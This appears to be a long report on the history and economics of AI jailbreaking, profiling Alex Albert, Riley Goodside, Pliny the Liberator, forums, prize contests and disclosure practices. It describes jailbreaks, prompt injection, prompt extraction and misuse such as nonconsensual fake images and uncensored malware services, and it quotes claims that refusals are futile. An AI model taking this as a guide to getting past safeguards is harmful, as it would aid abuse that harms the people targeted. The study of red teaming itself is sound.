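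Jailbreakers who shared their methods openly knew that companies read the same posts, and interviewees saw methods stop working from week to week. Many of the techniques that Inie and colleagues recorded had failed by the time they published, which they attribute partly to the group's openness. The researchers see this as a success, because fixing vulnerabilities was one of the aims. But some jailbreakers disliked the resulting chatbots, and one complained that their answers were so bland that the models seemed to have "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

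Other jailbreakers kept their prompts private without being paid or signing an agreement to do so. Shen and colleagues found Discord members who explicitly asked others not to copy certain prompts to public platforms, to avoid detection. Their motive resembled that of Digit and his friends in the antisec movement. As Levy would have expected, the secrecy didn't last. One cluster of prompts spread from Discord to the websites after 109 days and to Reddit after 142.

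Telling even one person about a vulnerability carries some risk. One interviewee noticed that a website that generated illustrated children's stories was open to attack. He didn't attack it, but he explained the problem to the person who had shown him the site. That person then attacked the site, which produced pictures of people being beheaded.

The same man nevertheless argued for telling developers in general about this type of attack, known as prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model. Nobody knew how to fix it. He thought nobody should build certain products until someone did, and that developers could avoid building them only if they knew about the attack. This is a better argument for publishing than the usual one, that publicity embarrasses vendors into fixing the problem, because it holds even when no fix is possible.

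Jailbreakers gained least by reporting a jailbreak to the company. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model makers and FlowGPT. When they submitted their paper, LMSYS was the only model maker that had acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team was investigating the prompts on its site. A hobbyist with one prompt had little reason to expect a better response than a university team with a large dataset.

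The companies reacted to public jailbreaks, though slowly. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the forum jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 large clusters. Five of the 55 got an answer from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than 95% of the time, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. The tests used versions of the two models from March 2023, so they don't show that this jailbreak worked on ChatGPT throughout that period. On the version OpenAI released that November, 39 of the 55 succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, and they found it fairly easy to get round.

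Academics have also made jailbreaks harder to withdraw. Shen et al. and Gasmi et al. both put the prompts they had gathered into datasets for other researchers. If a jailbreak scored 80 or more out of 100 for risk, Gasmi et al. would tell the vendor within 48 hours and wait 90 days before publishing it, but none scored above 47.

They infer from this that the most dangerous jailbreaks stay in private research or criminal circles. A lack of serious jailbreaks on public forums can't prove that others are hiding them, and a third of the score depended on how much attention a prompt had attracted, not on how dangerous it was. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which shows that stronger attacks than the ones on these forums existed and that some of the people who knew about them worked for a government.

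### Reddit's ban and X's new terms

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. Reddit banned it that month, and users said the company had given no warning. The ban notice cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal working of Reddit. Some members guessed that their prompts had endangered Reddit's deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI.

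A more concrete explanation comes from WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, which reported on 23 December that members had used the forum to make fake images of real women without their consent. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper that summarised the investigation, calls the forum a hub for such techniques. One member posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version showing her in a bikini, which another member supplied. Reddit's safety team removed the request and the image after WIRED told the company about them.

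The images may not have led to the ban. A spokesperson said that Reddit prohibits intimate images made without consent, but the company cited its rule against breaking the site when it banned the forum. Either way, the forum differed from the circle of three years earlier. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed said they meant no harm, and much of what they produced was silly. Some members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, however, were harming identifiable women, which had nothing to do with testing a safeguard or warning the public about it.

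X changed its terms of service at about the same time. Pliny the Liberator noticed that the new terms, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, banned jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. Users who broke the ban could lose their accounts. The terms also let X train its chatbot, Grok, on users' prompts and the replies they received.

It is unclear how far the ban extends to posts about chatbots other than Grok. But X makes a chatbot that jailbreakers attack and also owns the platform where many of them built their reputations. A jailbreaker who has never taken money from X, and has no contract with anyone, may still hesitate to embarrass it if he values his account enough.

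PiunikaWeb took the two decisions, together with GitHub's removal of some jailbreak collections, as a sign that the "jailbreaking free-for-all is over". It said the platforms' actions looked coordinated, but gave no evidence that they had consulted each other. Many members soon moved to Discord servers, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can close. Jailbreaks also remained on GitHub. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, which covers July 2025 to July 2026, Stevens reports activity there, on Telegram and on various forums.

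The move to Discord probably matters more than any fall in the number of jailbreaks. Anyone could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak without joining, including journalists, academics and employees of AI companies. A Discord server requires an invitation, and its members can more easily agree to keep a jailbreak secret. Outsiders may therefore see fewer jailbreaks than they did in 2023, even if people share as many and no company has hired any jailbreakers.

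### Jailbreaks for sale

Criminals and fraudsters use some of the same platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence group Open Measures, studied where they gather. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* (2026), he says people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell what they have on the messaging app Telegram. They use X for promotion, posting links to Discord and other places, though he calls this part more of an impression than a finding from data.

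His map overlaps with the hobbyists' own, and not everyone on it is a criminal. IT Brew points out that breaking an AI company's rules can be legal, which makes it hard to tell who intends a crime. The same Discord channel may help both a bored student and someone who plans to resell the result.

Security companies have described the selling in more detail. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* covers June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It describes people on hidden forums discussing alleged jailbreaks of the new models, and a Telegram channel offering jailbreaks for earlier versions of Claude. Stevens found conversations that resembled a marketplace, and also private messages. For *Threat Zone 2026* (2026), the Russian company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels. These posts mention AI models and tools of all kinds, so the total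 indicates interest in AI rather than the number of jailbreaks on offer.

All of these companies sell protection against the threats they describe, so they have some reason to make the trade look large. Prompts offered for sale may also go unsold or be worthless. Stevens writes that many of the early jailbreak prompts in circulation were unverified and often did not work. The difficulty of proof that Miller described is worse here because the whole product is a piece of text, and the AI company may block it soon after the sale.

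Some sellers now offer a service instead of a prompt. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the security company Sophos had found a subscription to an AI that lacked the usual restrictions and could write malicious software. Its seller advertised it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. Subscribers can't copy and share the service as they could a prompt. If it runs on a model that never had safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI can't stop it by fixing their own models, and its customers don't need to hire a jailbreaker.

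## Alex Albert: from a jailbreak website to a job at Anthropic

Alex Albert shared his jailbreaks for free. In early 2023, when he was a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, he launched Jailbreak Chat, the website where visitors voted on jailbreak prompts. By the end of June he had a job at Anthropic.

### A website for other people's prompts

In the summer of 2022, Albert and his friends amused themselves by getting GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to say funny things. After ChatGPT came out, he found the jailbreak forums on Reddit and was soon writing new prompts almost every day. He described this period in April 2023 on an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. The forums were disorganised, he said, and people had to hunt for posts from months before. He collected prompts from Reddit and elsewhere,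 added his own, and made each one easy to copy and link to. He had planned a section for each company's chatbot, but dropped the idea when he found that the same prompts worked on all of them with slight changes.

New submissions appeared on the site after a brief check, with the most popular prompts at the top, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt could fall in the ranking after a company blocked it. Albert also scored each jailbreak by testing it on GPT-3.5 with about 50 questions, ranging from a request for a swear word to questions about serious violence, and having the same model judge whether each reply was offensive. The score was rough because an offensive joke counted as much as instructions for a weapon.

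In February he started a newsletter, The Prompt Report, which he told Metz had several thousand followers. He also followed the hobbyists' custom of giving credit. He asked a master's student at Georgia Tech for permission before turning the student's idea into a more general jailbreak.

Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, the research group that published Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers, saw Albert as the latest in a long line of people who broke new technology to see how it worked. She traced that line back to people who tricked the telephone system in the 1950s. Most of the jailbreaks she saw looked playful to her, but she thought people could use them in less playful ways.

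### "Sunlight's the best disinfectant"

Albert said he had built the site for fun and that this was still his main reason for running it. He also thought publishing jailbreaks was good for the public, because he did not want "a group of 200 researchers" to be the only people discussing what language models could do. He called jailbreaks "the clickbait of the AI world" because people came to see what ChatGPT had said and then started to ask what limits it should have.

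He also hoped that researchers with more resources would study techniques he could only describe. He wanted OpenAI to reconsider how it trained its models to refuse, because he believed the training made the models less capable and their answers robotic.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) took 78 prompts from Albert's site for what it calls the first dataset of ChatGPT jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues included the site in their larger collection. Albert said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI looked at the site and used ideas from it to improve its models, though he did not say how he knew. He saw ChatGPT change about every two weeks until GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The updates blocked some jailbreaks but never all of them.

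His precautions against harm are less convincing. He posted a jailbreak only after it got the model to answer his most dangerous questions, such as how to make a weapon. He withheld those answers and published the prompt with a milder example, perhaps a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. But anyone who copied the prompt could ask the dangerous questions. Under the limited disclosure that CERT/CC describes, he would have withheld the prompt.

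Albert replied that a determined person could find much of this information online. He had also noticed that GPT-4's answers stayed vague even when a jailbreak worked. The second point was probably his better defence in 2023, but it did not apply to every chatbot. He had tried one of the same jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude and was "a little shocked" at how specific some of the answers were. He accepted that he might have to be more discreet about stronger models, and said GPT-5 "could be a whole different ballgame".

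### Brockman's remark and OpenAI's bounty

By early April 2023, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had retweeted one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and written that OpenAI was "considering starting a bounty program" or a network of red teamers, Metz reported. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," Brockman added, and he expected the stakes to rise a lot over time. Taken literally, this means OpenAI released its models partly so that people like Albert would attack them, though it was not yet paying them to do so.

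OpenAI announced a bug bounty a few days later, on the morning Albert recorded the podcast. Jailbreaks were first on the list of things it would not pay for. Albert wondered whether the company's talk about safety was "lip service", and whether it wanted people to do this work for free. He said he had never done it for the money, but he thought the exclusion showed that OpenAI was not very worried about jailbreaks.

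In a similar situation in 2009, Charlie Miller refused to hand over any more free bugs. Albert kept giving his findings away, and told the podcast's host that he would probably post his latest one as soon as they finished talking. AI companies later started paying for jailbreaks, on terms that varied considerably.

### From Claude's weaknesses to a job

The host, Nathan Labenz, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. When Albert described Claude's detailed answers, Labenz offered to introduce him to people at Anthropic so he could share his findings. They talked again in 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*. Albert thanked Labenz and said that after their first conversation he had contacted people at several AI companies, then gone through Anthropic's hiring process. It isn't clear how much the introduction mattered, but Albert's public remarks about Claude's weaknesses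 evidently did not stop Anthropic from hiring him. In 1991, by contrast, General Motors said it would never hire people like Comsec's founders.

Albert announced his new job at Anthropic on 30 June 2023 in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (2023), an issue of his newsletter. He had just graduated and moved to another state, and was now a "resident prompt engineer", someone who words instructions so that a model does what its user wants. He told readers he would stop sending reports in the old style but would keep sharing news about prompting, and said he was as committed as ever to "demystifying what's happening in AI". He did not mention jailbreaks or Jailbreak Chat.

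At Anthropic he helped large corporate customers write prompts, evaluated and fine-tuned models, and worked on the launch of Claude 3. In 2024 he took charge of developer relations, which helps outside programmers build with Claude. AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Alex Albert*, also lists product work, partnerships with start-ups and a job leading "Claude Relations". By May 2026 he was a research product manager, according to Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026). Before training began, his team chose what the next model should be especially good at, such as coding. He also worked on user feedback and Claude's character.

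None of these was mainly a security job, whereas L0pht's members joined @stake to get paid for security research. But Albert had not given up jailbreaking. He told Labenz in 2024 that trying to break each new version of Claude had become "part of my job", and that he didn't think he would ever stop. He used to post his findings publicly, but Anthropic could now keep such findings private.

### After Jailbreak Chat

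Shen and colleagues found that Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, the month before Albert announced his job. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes the site as maintained until 2024 and includes a screenshot from 9 June 2023. Both accounts can be true if the site stayed online without new prompts. Albert may have stopped because he was about to join Anthropic, but he was also finishing his degree and moving house twice, and there is no evidence that Anthropic asked him to stop.

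Accounts of Albert's later career mention no jailbreak that he published after Anthropic hired him. This is weak evidence that he stopped publishing them, because most of the accounts are about his work on products, but it fits what he chose to talk about. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, has tagged 13 posts with Albert's name, including one from 2025 that quotes him on improvements to Claude's web search.

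Albert did continue to publish other things. AI Engineer singles out an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus had to find one fact hidden among unrelated documents, and its response suggested that somebody had planted the fact there. The result exposed a weakness in a common kind of test and was good publicity for Claude.

He also gave free advice on defence. In his 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he told developers to have a small, cheap model screen each request before the main model answered it. Labenz described his volunteer project to test other companies' apps in public. He had found some that would imitate a politician's voice and call any number he gave them. Albert called the project "super awesome", so he still approved of public red teaming, at least when other people tested products from companies other than his own.

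The public probably lost little when Jailbreak Chat stopped, because its prompts survived in research datasets and other websites quickly replaced it. It had also supplied only a small share of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, at most 104 of 1,405.

### Riley Goodside at Scale AI

Riley Goodside made a similar move slightly earlier, but stayed closer to security. He had been a data scientist at companies including the dating apps OkCupid and Grindr. He first encountered a language model in 2021, in a text game whose players discovered they could raise their scores by asking for points. In September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, he became known on Twitter for screenshots of prompt injection, which Willison wrote about on his blog.

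Scale AI then hired him as a prompt engineer. Companies that build language models can pay Scale to attack their models and look for weak spots. In July 2023, Goodside told Albergotti (2023), in *What does an AI prompt engineer actually do?*, that much of his recent work was on Scale's red-teaming products. He said he had joined to make models safer, more reliable and more capable, because few jobs let anyone work on that directly. TWIML's short profile *Riley Goodside* also describes red teaming as his focus. He was still at Scale in July 2024, when he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*.

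Goodside kept posting after Scale hired him. Interconnects' *Interviewing Riley Goodside on the science of prompting*, which covers OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, introduces him as someone who regularly posts prompts that bring out notable behaviour in popular models. In 2025 Willison credited him with spotting that OpenAI had quietly given more of its models a tool for running code. He had found a product feature rather than a flaw, but the discovery shows that he was still examining other companies' models in public.

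He also criticised how companies trained them, telling Albergotti that many people were "justifiably annoyed" by chatbots that refused harmless requests and that he missed the "elegance" of models that never refused. Scale's customers included companies that built such chatbots. But his complaint was much milder than Dan Geer's attack on Microsoft and named no client, so it is weak evidence of how much criticism Scale would have tolerated.

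His posts advertised the skill Scale was selling, so the company had a commercial reason to welcome them, just as @stake did with its advisories. The posts contain nothing about what he found for Scale's clients, and in the interview with Albergotti he described the service but gave no results from it.

### Whether they sold out

Both men took money and were open about it. There is little evidence of how free Albert was to criticise Anthropic once he worked there. In 2023 he had joked that he was "just one guy" getting past safeguards on which OpenAI had spent six months. In 2024 his sharpest comment on Anthropic was that it had explained its policy on customers' data badly, and he immediately explained the policy himself. While in charge of developer relations, he could hardly have mocked Anthropic's safeguards as he had mocked OpenAI's. But he may not have wanted to, since he had praised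 Anthropic's thinking about AI safety before he worked there.

The charge that paid hackers stop publishing fits Albert best. He appears to have stopped posting jailbreaks around the time he was hired, while Goodside continued to post prompts that made models behave strangely. Their employers' businesses may explain some of this difference. Anthropic would have had to fix any Claude jailbreak that Albert published, whereas Scale could attract customers by showing flaws in other companies' models. Apple and Google had differed in a similar way over iPhone jailbreaks. But Albert had been building applications with language models before ChatGPT came out, so he might have moved into product work anyway.

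Goodside's and Albert's careers show that someone who posted jailbreaks or prompt injections openly could get a good job in AI, in Albert's case within months. Bugtraq had helped hackers get jobs in the same way in the 1990s. The two careers are much weaker evidence about the prospects of the artists and other outsiders whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, because Goodside had years of experience with data, and Albert had a computer science degree and had worked as a software engineer at Google. People who posted jailbreaks and applied for such jobs without success are also much harder to find.

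## Pliny the Liberator: paid contracts alongside public jailbreaks

Pliny the Liberator, the best-known jailbreaker, has taken money since at least 2024 and still posts jailbreaks, whereas Albert seems to have stopped when Anthropic hired him. Pliny also calls himself Pliny the Prompter and keeps his real name secret. His pseudonym comes from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius while it was erupting.

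### From a few Twitter friends to 40,000 members

OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10.30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2.29 that afternoon, Pliny posted a prompt on X that got round its restrictions. VentureBeat (2024) later interviewed him by direct message and printed the prompt in full. The article's examples of what the prompt unlocked were fairly mild, such as explicit song lyrics and an attempt to read an X-ray, but Pliny had also got models to explain how to make methamphetamine.

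Pliny told VentureBeat that he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, with no previous experience. A few Twitter friends who had noticed his posts were the first to join him. They challenged each other to make customised versions of ChatGPT reveal their hidden instructions, and invented red-teaming games. The group became a Discord server called BASI. VentureBeat dates the server to May 2023, a few months before Pliny says he began, so one of the dates is probably wrong. He said the server's ultimate goal was "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which seems to explain the name.

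By December 2025 the BASI server had about 40,000 members, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast episode with Pliny and his colleague John V. It holds competitions and has a few small partnerships, on the condition that the partners publish everything. Many members have told Pliny that they learned jailbreaking there. Pliny himself practised on Gandalf, a free online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a chatbot.

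John V said that several AI security start-ups copy what people post on the BASI server and use it to build their products, which he found "hilarious". Companies had used the first jailbreakers' posts on Twitter in the same way.

Pliny also keeps a public collection of prompts called Libertas. He believes that AI companies train their models on it to teach them to resist his jailbreaks. As evidence, he points to a marker from his prompts that has turned up in AI-written WhatsApp messages on unrelated subjects. If he is right, this training has also taught the models some of his style.

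Pliny also leads BT6 with John V. The group, which describes itself as a white-hat hacker collective, is much smaller than BASI, with 28 members it calls operators. Members include Jason Haddix, a well-known security tester, and Joey Melo, who had worked for Pangea, a start-up bought by the security company CrowdStrike. One of the podcast's hosts said the group had been "kinda stealth" until then. Like L0pht before its merger, BT6 does both research and paid work, and its members already have connections in the industry that might hire them.

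By then, Pliny was known well beyond these circles. Time (2025) included him in that year's list of the 100 most influential people in AI and reported that he had more than 100,000 followers on X. It listed him as one of the "thinkers", along with Pope Leo XIV and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

### Why he jailbreaks

Pliny says he jailbreaks models partly because he hates being told he can't do something. He told VentureBeat that each new jailbreak felt like "a personal victory" over companies with far more money and researchers. He also wanted people to learn what the models could really do, and to get useful answers the models refused to give, including jokes, songs and medical or financial analysis.

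His larger claims are harder to assess. In 2024 he said that taking the "chains" off AI models would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. On the podcast he predicted that human minds and AI would grow together, so limits on one would become limits on the other. He therefore sees jailbreaking as a matter of free speech and freedom of information.

He also argues that training a model to refuse more does little for public safety, because an experienced attacker will quickly switch to another model, and that it makes the model less capable and less creative. He thinks strong refusals mainly help with publicity and business customers. FAR.AI's figures support his point about switching, since an attacker has little reason to attack the hardest model when another is easy to break. But switching works only if the easier model is good enough for the attacker's purpose,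 so his argument is weakest for the most capable models, which their makers have the most reason to restrict.

The same figures count against his claim that safeguards are more or less fruitless, since some models are now far harder to break than others. Pliny said in 2024 that no company had ever fully blocked one of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would revive any that seemed to fail. But VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had blocked the GPT-4o prompt. Both could be true if OpenAI had blocked the exact wording but not the idea behind it.

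When VentureBeat asked about people who consider jailbreaking dangerous, Pliny answered that responsible red teaming was the best chance of finding harmful flaws and fixing them in time. He thought most companies saw it as a public service, and that "in a way we're helping do their job for them". This fits badly with his view that the fixes are futile and spoil the models, because publishing his prompts helps companies train the refusals he objects to.

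He was also not very convincing about harm to other people. The interviewer raised the fake images of Taylor Swift that people had made with a Microsoft tool, and noted that BASI members had shared pictures of her drinking. Pliny responded by asking whether the user, the company or the model was responsible for such an image. The question is reasonable, but he did not answer it, even though he runs a server where people post such pictures.

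Pliny's openness produced at least one useful warning. John V recalled that Pliny had written on X about how attackers could direct groups of AI agents to carry out a hacking campaign. About eleven months later, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in this way. Pliny had worked out the method while jailbreaking an earlier version of Claude. John V complained that the companies had reacted to the attack instead of preparing for it. If he is right, the warning seems to have changed little.

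### What he sells

In 2024 Pliny described his income as "contract work, including some red teaming". He named no clients. He said AI companies had contacted him and been "quite impressed", but he did not believe any government agency or private contractor had tried to buy jailbreaks from him.

OpenAI reportedly gave him some short-term work, and it also banned his account. The ban presumably came after his interview with VentureBeat, in which he said he had received several warnings but no company had ever banned him. Giving someone work and also banning him is odd but not necessarily inconsistent, because a contract gives a tester permission for agreed tests and would not usually cover jailbreaks he posts on X in his own time.

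John V. said on the podcast that BT6 believes in "radical transparency and radical open source", but that when a leading company wants the group to test something new, the contract often forbids them to talk about it. BT6 then asks the company to publish the data, he said, and the company loses interest. He complained that every company wanted the group to be its "little dirty secret". "We're open source up until we can't be," he said, explaining that if BT6 has to choose between publishing and getting access to the newest technology, it takes the access.

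So BT6 has accepted non-disclosure as a condition of some of its work. John V was speaking for the group and did not say which contracts Pliny had worked on himself. But the two men have worked on contracts together, and Pliny did not contradict him. How much they have found and kept private is unknown, as it was with @stake.

Pliny said that he and his colleagues try to avoid paid work on a model's personality or on "lobotomization", his term for training a model to refuse more. Instead, they look for holes in the software around the model, such as a way to make an AI agent leak someone's credit card number, and advise the client to fix that software before considering retraining.

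If he keeps to this, companies pay him to find leaks, but nobody pays him to withhold the prompts that overcome refusals, which he publishes for free. This is a sensible way to stay independent, but outsiders have to take his word for it because his clients and results are secret, and it is not clear what he did for OpenAI.

Pliny has also received grant funding. In June 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) named him as one of eight recipients of the latest grants from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It described his subject as prompt writing and the boundaries of AI systems, and did not state the amount. He has reportedly received a grant from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm. This may be the same grant or a separate, personal one.

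The firm stressed that the money was "not an investment", so Pliny does not owe it a profit. John V argued on the podcast that people who take investors' money become "beholden to a return on investment", which pulls them away from open research. One of the hosts, who invests in security companies himself, largely agreed. But a donor can also have interests, and these grants support AI development outside the major laboratories, a purpose that Pliny's complaints about those laboratories suit well. He might have made those complaints without the money, since he had been making them for at least a year.

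Pliny said on the podcast that he was happy to accept donations and grants, which would go straight to "the mission", and that he had never meant to get rich. He said people had put "a lot of temptation" in front of him in the previous two years. He did not say what they had offered, but the money he passed up on two occasions is publicly documented.

### Anthropic's challenge and OpenAI's prize

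In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters, called constitutional classifiers, in a challenge with eight levels. People on X urged Pliny to try, and he told the story on the podcast ten months later.

Pliny adapted one of his old prompts and got through about four levels. Then the website stopped showing him new questions. He submitted his previous answer again, the site accepted it, and he repeated this until a message appeared saying that he had finished. He explained on X what had happened and posted a video. Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug in the interface and that its servers showed no winner so far. It added that people were welcome to keep trying. Pliny was back at the first level.

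Neither Pliny nor Anthropic seems to have thought that he had really beaten all eight levels. They disagreed about what Anthropic owed the people testing its filters. Pliny asked why he should start again, and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was "farming from the community for free". He announced that he would not take part unless it did, though he expected the company to offer a reward instead. Anthropic added a reward of $20,000 or $30,000 (Pliny did not remember which) but kept the data private, so he stayed out.

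He also argued with Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. One of the podcast's hosts thought Anthropic had changed the requirements partway through by asking for the same jailbreak to work on all eight levels. Pliny was unsure what counted as one jailbreak when the questions changed and the conversation had several turns. He also said that the AI model judging the answers made many mistakes in both directions. Anthropic's condition makes sense if the company wanted to know whether a universal jailbreak existed, since eight separate tricks would not show that. But if Anthropic did not make the condition clear at the start, participants had reason to be annoyed.

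Pliny's demand for the data matters more than the bug. Anthropic had asked strangers to help improve a commercial product, and only Anthropic would learn from all their attempts. Other researchers could have used those attempts to test their own filters, as they used the prompts from Albert's website. Pliny did not say what reason Anthropic gave for refusing. One obvious possible reason is that releasing successful attacks would help people get dangerous requests past the filters.

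A delay could meet much of that objection, and Pliny was willing to accept one. He said on the podcast that contributors deserved to see the results of their work, but that "it can be on delay", and that it was fine to withhold data from a direct enemy. His position is closer to coordinated disclosure than his slogans suggest. When the contest HackAPrompt created a track in his name, his only condition was open data, and the organisers published the data.

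He gave up a chance at a larger sum that August. OpenAI had released models whose weights anyone could download and announced a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Pliny jailbroke the models on the first day and published his findings instead of submitting them privately, which probably made them ineligible for the prize. Early warning would also have been less useful to OpenAI than usual, because the company could not change copies people had already downloaded.

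These two refusals are the best evidence that money has not bought Pliny's silence about jailbreaks. Unlike Miller and his colleagues, who had refused to hand over flaws without payment, Pliny turned down payment when the results would stay private. He is less strict about contracts, where the reward includes early access to new technology. That access apparently tempts him more than prize money does.

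### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a powerful model with strict safeguards in areas such as hacking and biology. The system automatically hands requests in these areas to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Soon afterwards Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. X's new terms, which he had publicised, evidently did not stop him from posting jailbreaks of another company's model.

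Anthropic rejected the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A spokesperson said that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By the company's account, Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. Separate classifiers guard against the worst dangers, and they keep working even if the model complies.

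The company also examined his examples and said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

One possible explanation for the first point is that the system passed some of Pliny's requests to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic designed it to do, without him knowing which model was answering. The second point is harder for outsiders to judge, because they would need expert knowledge of each subject to say whether an answer gave real help. Screenshots can't settle it either. A careful jailbreaker would find it difficult to prove such a claim fully, because that would require publishing dangerous instructions.

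Much of the dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. If the model's own refusals count as safeguards, Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic was using a narrower definition that covers only the most serious failures. Its *Usage Policy* forbids any bypassing of its products' guardrails, so a user could break this rule without achieving what the company's spokesperson would call a jailbreak.

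Whether Pliny had defeated the classifiers matters more for public safety, and the evidence on that favours Anthropic. His screenshots did not demonstrate a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's toolkit found none the following month. The toolkit's result is not conclusive, because human experts find attacks that it misses.

Not everyone accepted that the safeguards had held. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. A reader's comment below the post credits Pliny, but it is unclear whether Schneier was referring to Pliny's claim.

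### The technique he kept back

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a new technique that he called universal and said he would withhold it for a disclosure period, which was unusual for him. He cited the political climate and his fear of "more model bans". A month earlier, new export controls and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 had shown that people could lose access to a model altogether.

Pliny had already said that a delay was acceptable for shared data. The usual reason for a delay is to let the vendor prepare a fix, but this time he was worried that the authorities would react to a jailbreak by taking the model away from everyone. Publishing would then have worked against the freer access to AI that he wants.

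His fear also reverses the old argument for full disclosure. Bugtraq's supporters expected an embarrassing post to force a vendor to repair its product. If a government responds to such a post by restricting the product, both the finder and the vendor have a reason to keep quiet. People who rely on the model would then hear less about its weaknesses, even though no company had paid anyone or asked for an NDA.

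The announcement can also be seen less favorably, because Pliny could gain credit for a universal technique without releasing it, and others had no good way to check that it worked. Anthropic had just disputed a claim he had backed with screenshots. He could have given the technique to an independent tester. He could also have published a hash of it, as Miller did with his Linux exploit, to prove later that he had it in July, though a hash would not show that the technique worked. Still, his record makes it likely that he had found something.

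It is unclear whether he has published the technique since, or which companies he told about it. If he meant the 90 days customary in software, that period ended on 22 October. A delay with no end date amounts to non-disclosure, so whether he releases the details is a better test of his intentions than the announcement was.

### Few accusations of selling out

L0pht's merger and Hotz's job at Facebook both led people to ask publicly whether hackers had sold out. The same charge against Pliny is hard to find. VentureBeat asked about his income, but its critical questions were about danger and deepfakes. The podcast's hosts admired his independence. His statements about temptation and wealth come closest to answering the charge, though he seems to have made them without being accused.

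One likely reason is that he kept giving jailbreaks away after companies began to pay him. Hackers complained about L0pht partly because they feared losing its advisories, and Pliny's followers had lost very little before July 2026. His clients are also mostly unknown, so critics can't compare what he publishes with a list of customers, as they could when Geer of @stake wrote about Microsoft.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell how freely he can criticise those who pay him. He did criticise AI companies on the podcast, saying it was a shame that the laboratories were putting their vast resources into business products instead of "the fun stuff". He and John V also joked that Anthropic had only just discovered a type of attack they had used for years. But there is no sign that Anthropic was ever a client. OpenAI reportedly was, and in August 2025 he still chose to embarrass it on the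 day it released its new models. Without dates for his work there, it is unclear whether he was criticising a current client, a former one or a company that had yet to hire him.

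## Contests and testing companies that pay jailbreakers

Pliny turned down prize money when the organisers were going to keep the results private. Thousands of less famous jailbreakers have competed for such prizes, and a few of them now test AI models for a living. The two best-known contests are HackAPrompt, which a university researcher founded, and the one run by Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh. HackAPrompt has published hundreds of thousands of its contestants' prompts, while Gray Swan sells what its contestants discover to AI companies and other businesses.

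### HackAPrompt

Sander Schulhoff, the founder of HackAPrompt, came from research and teaching. According to Harvard's biography of him, he is an AI researcher from the University of Maryland who published an online guide to prompting two months before ChatGPT came out. His first contest, in 2023, drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries.

Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe their contest in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. It had ten puzzles, each of which gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. The contestant had to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. A computer could check the answers, and nobody had to produce anything dangerous to win. Contestants solved nine of the ten puzzles within days, although the organisers had believed the puzzles were robust. Nobody solved the last, which accepted only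 emojis.

The contestants wrote more than 600,000 prompts, which the organisers published without names. Four of the winners became co-authors of the paper, which won an award at a leading conference on language processing.

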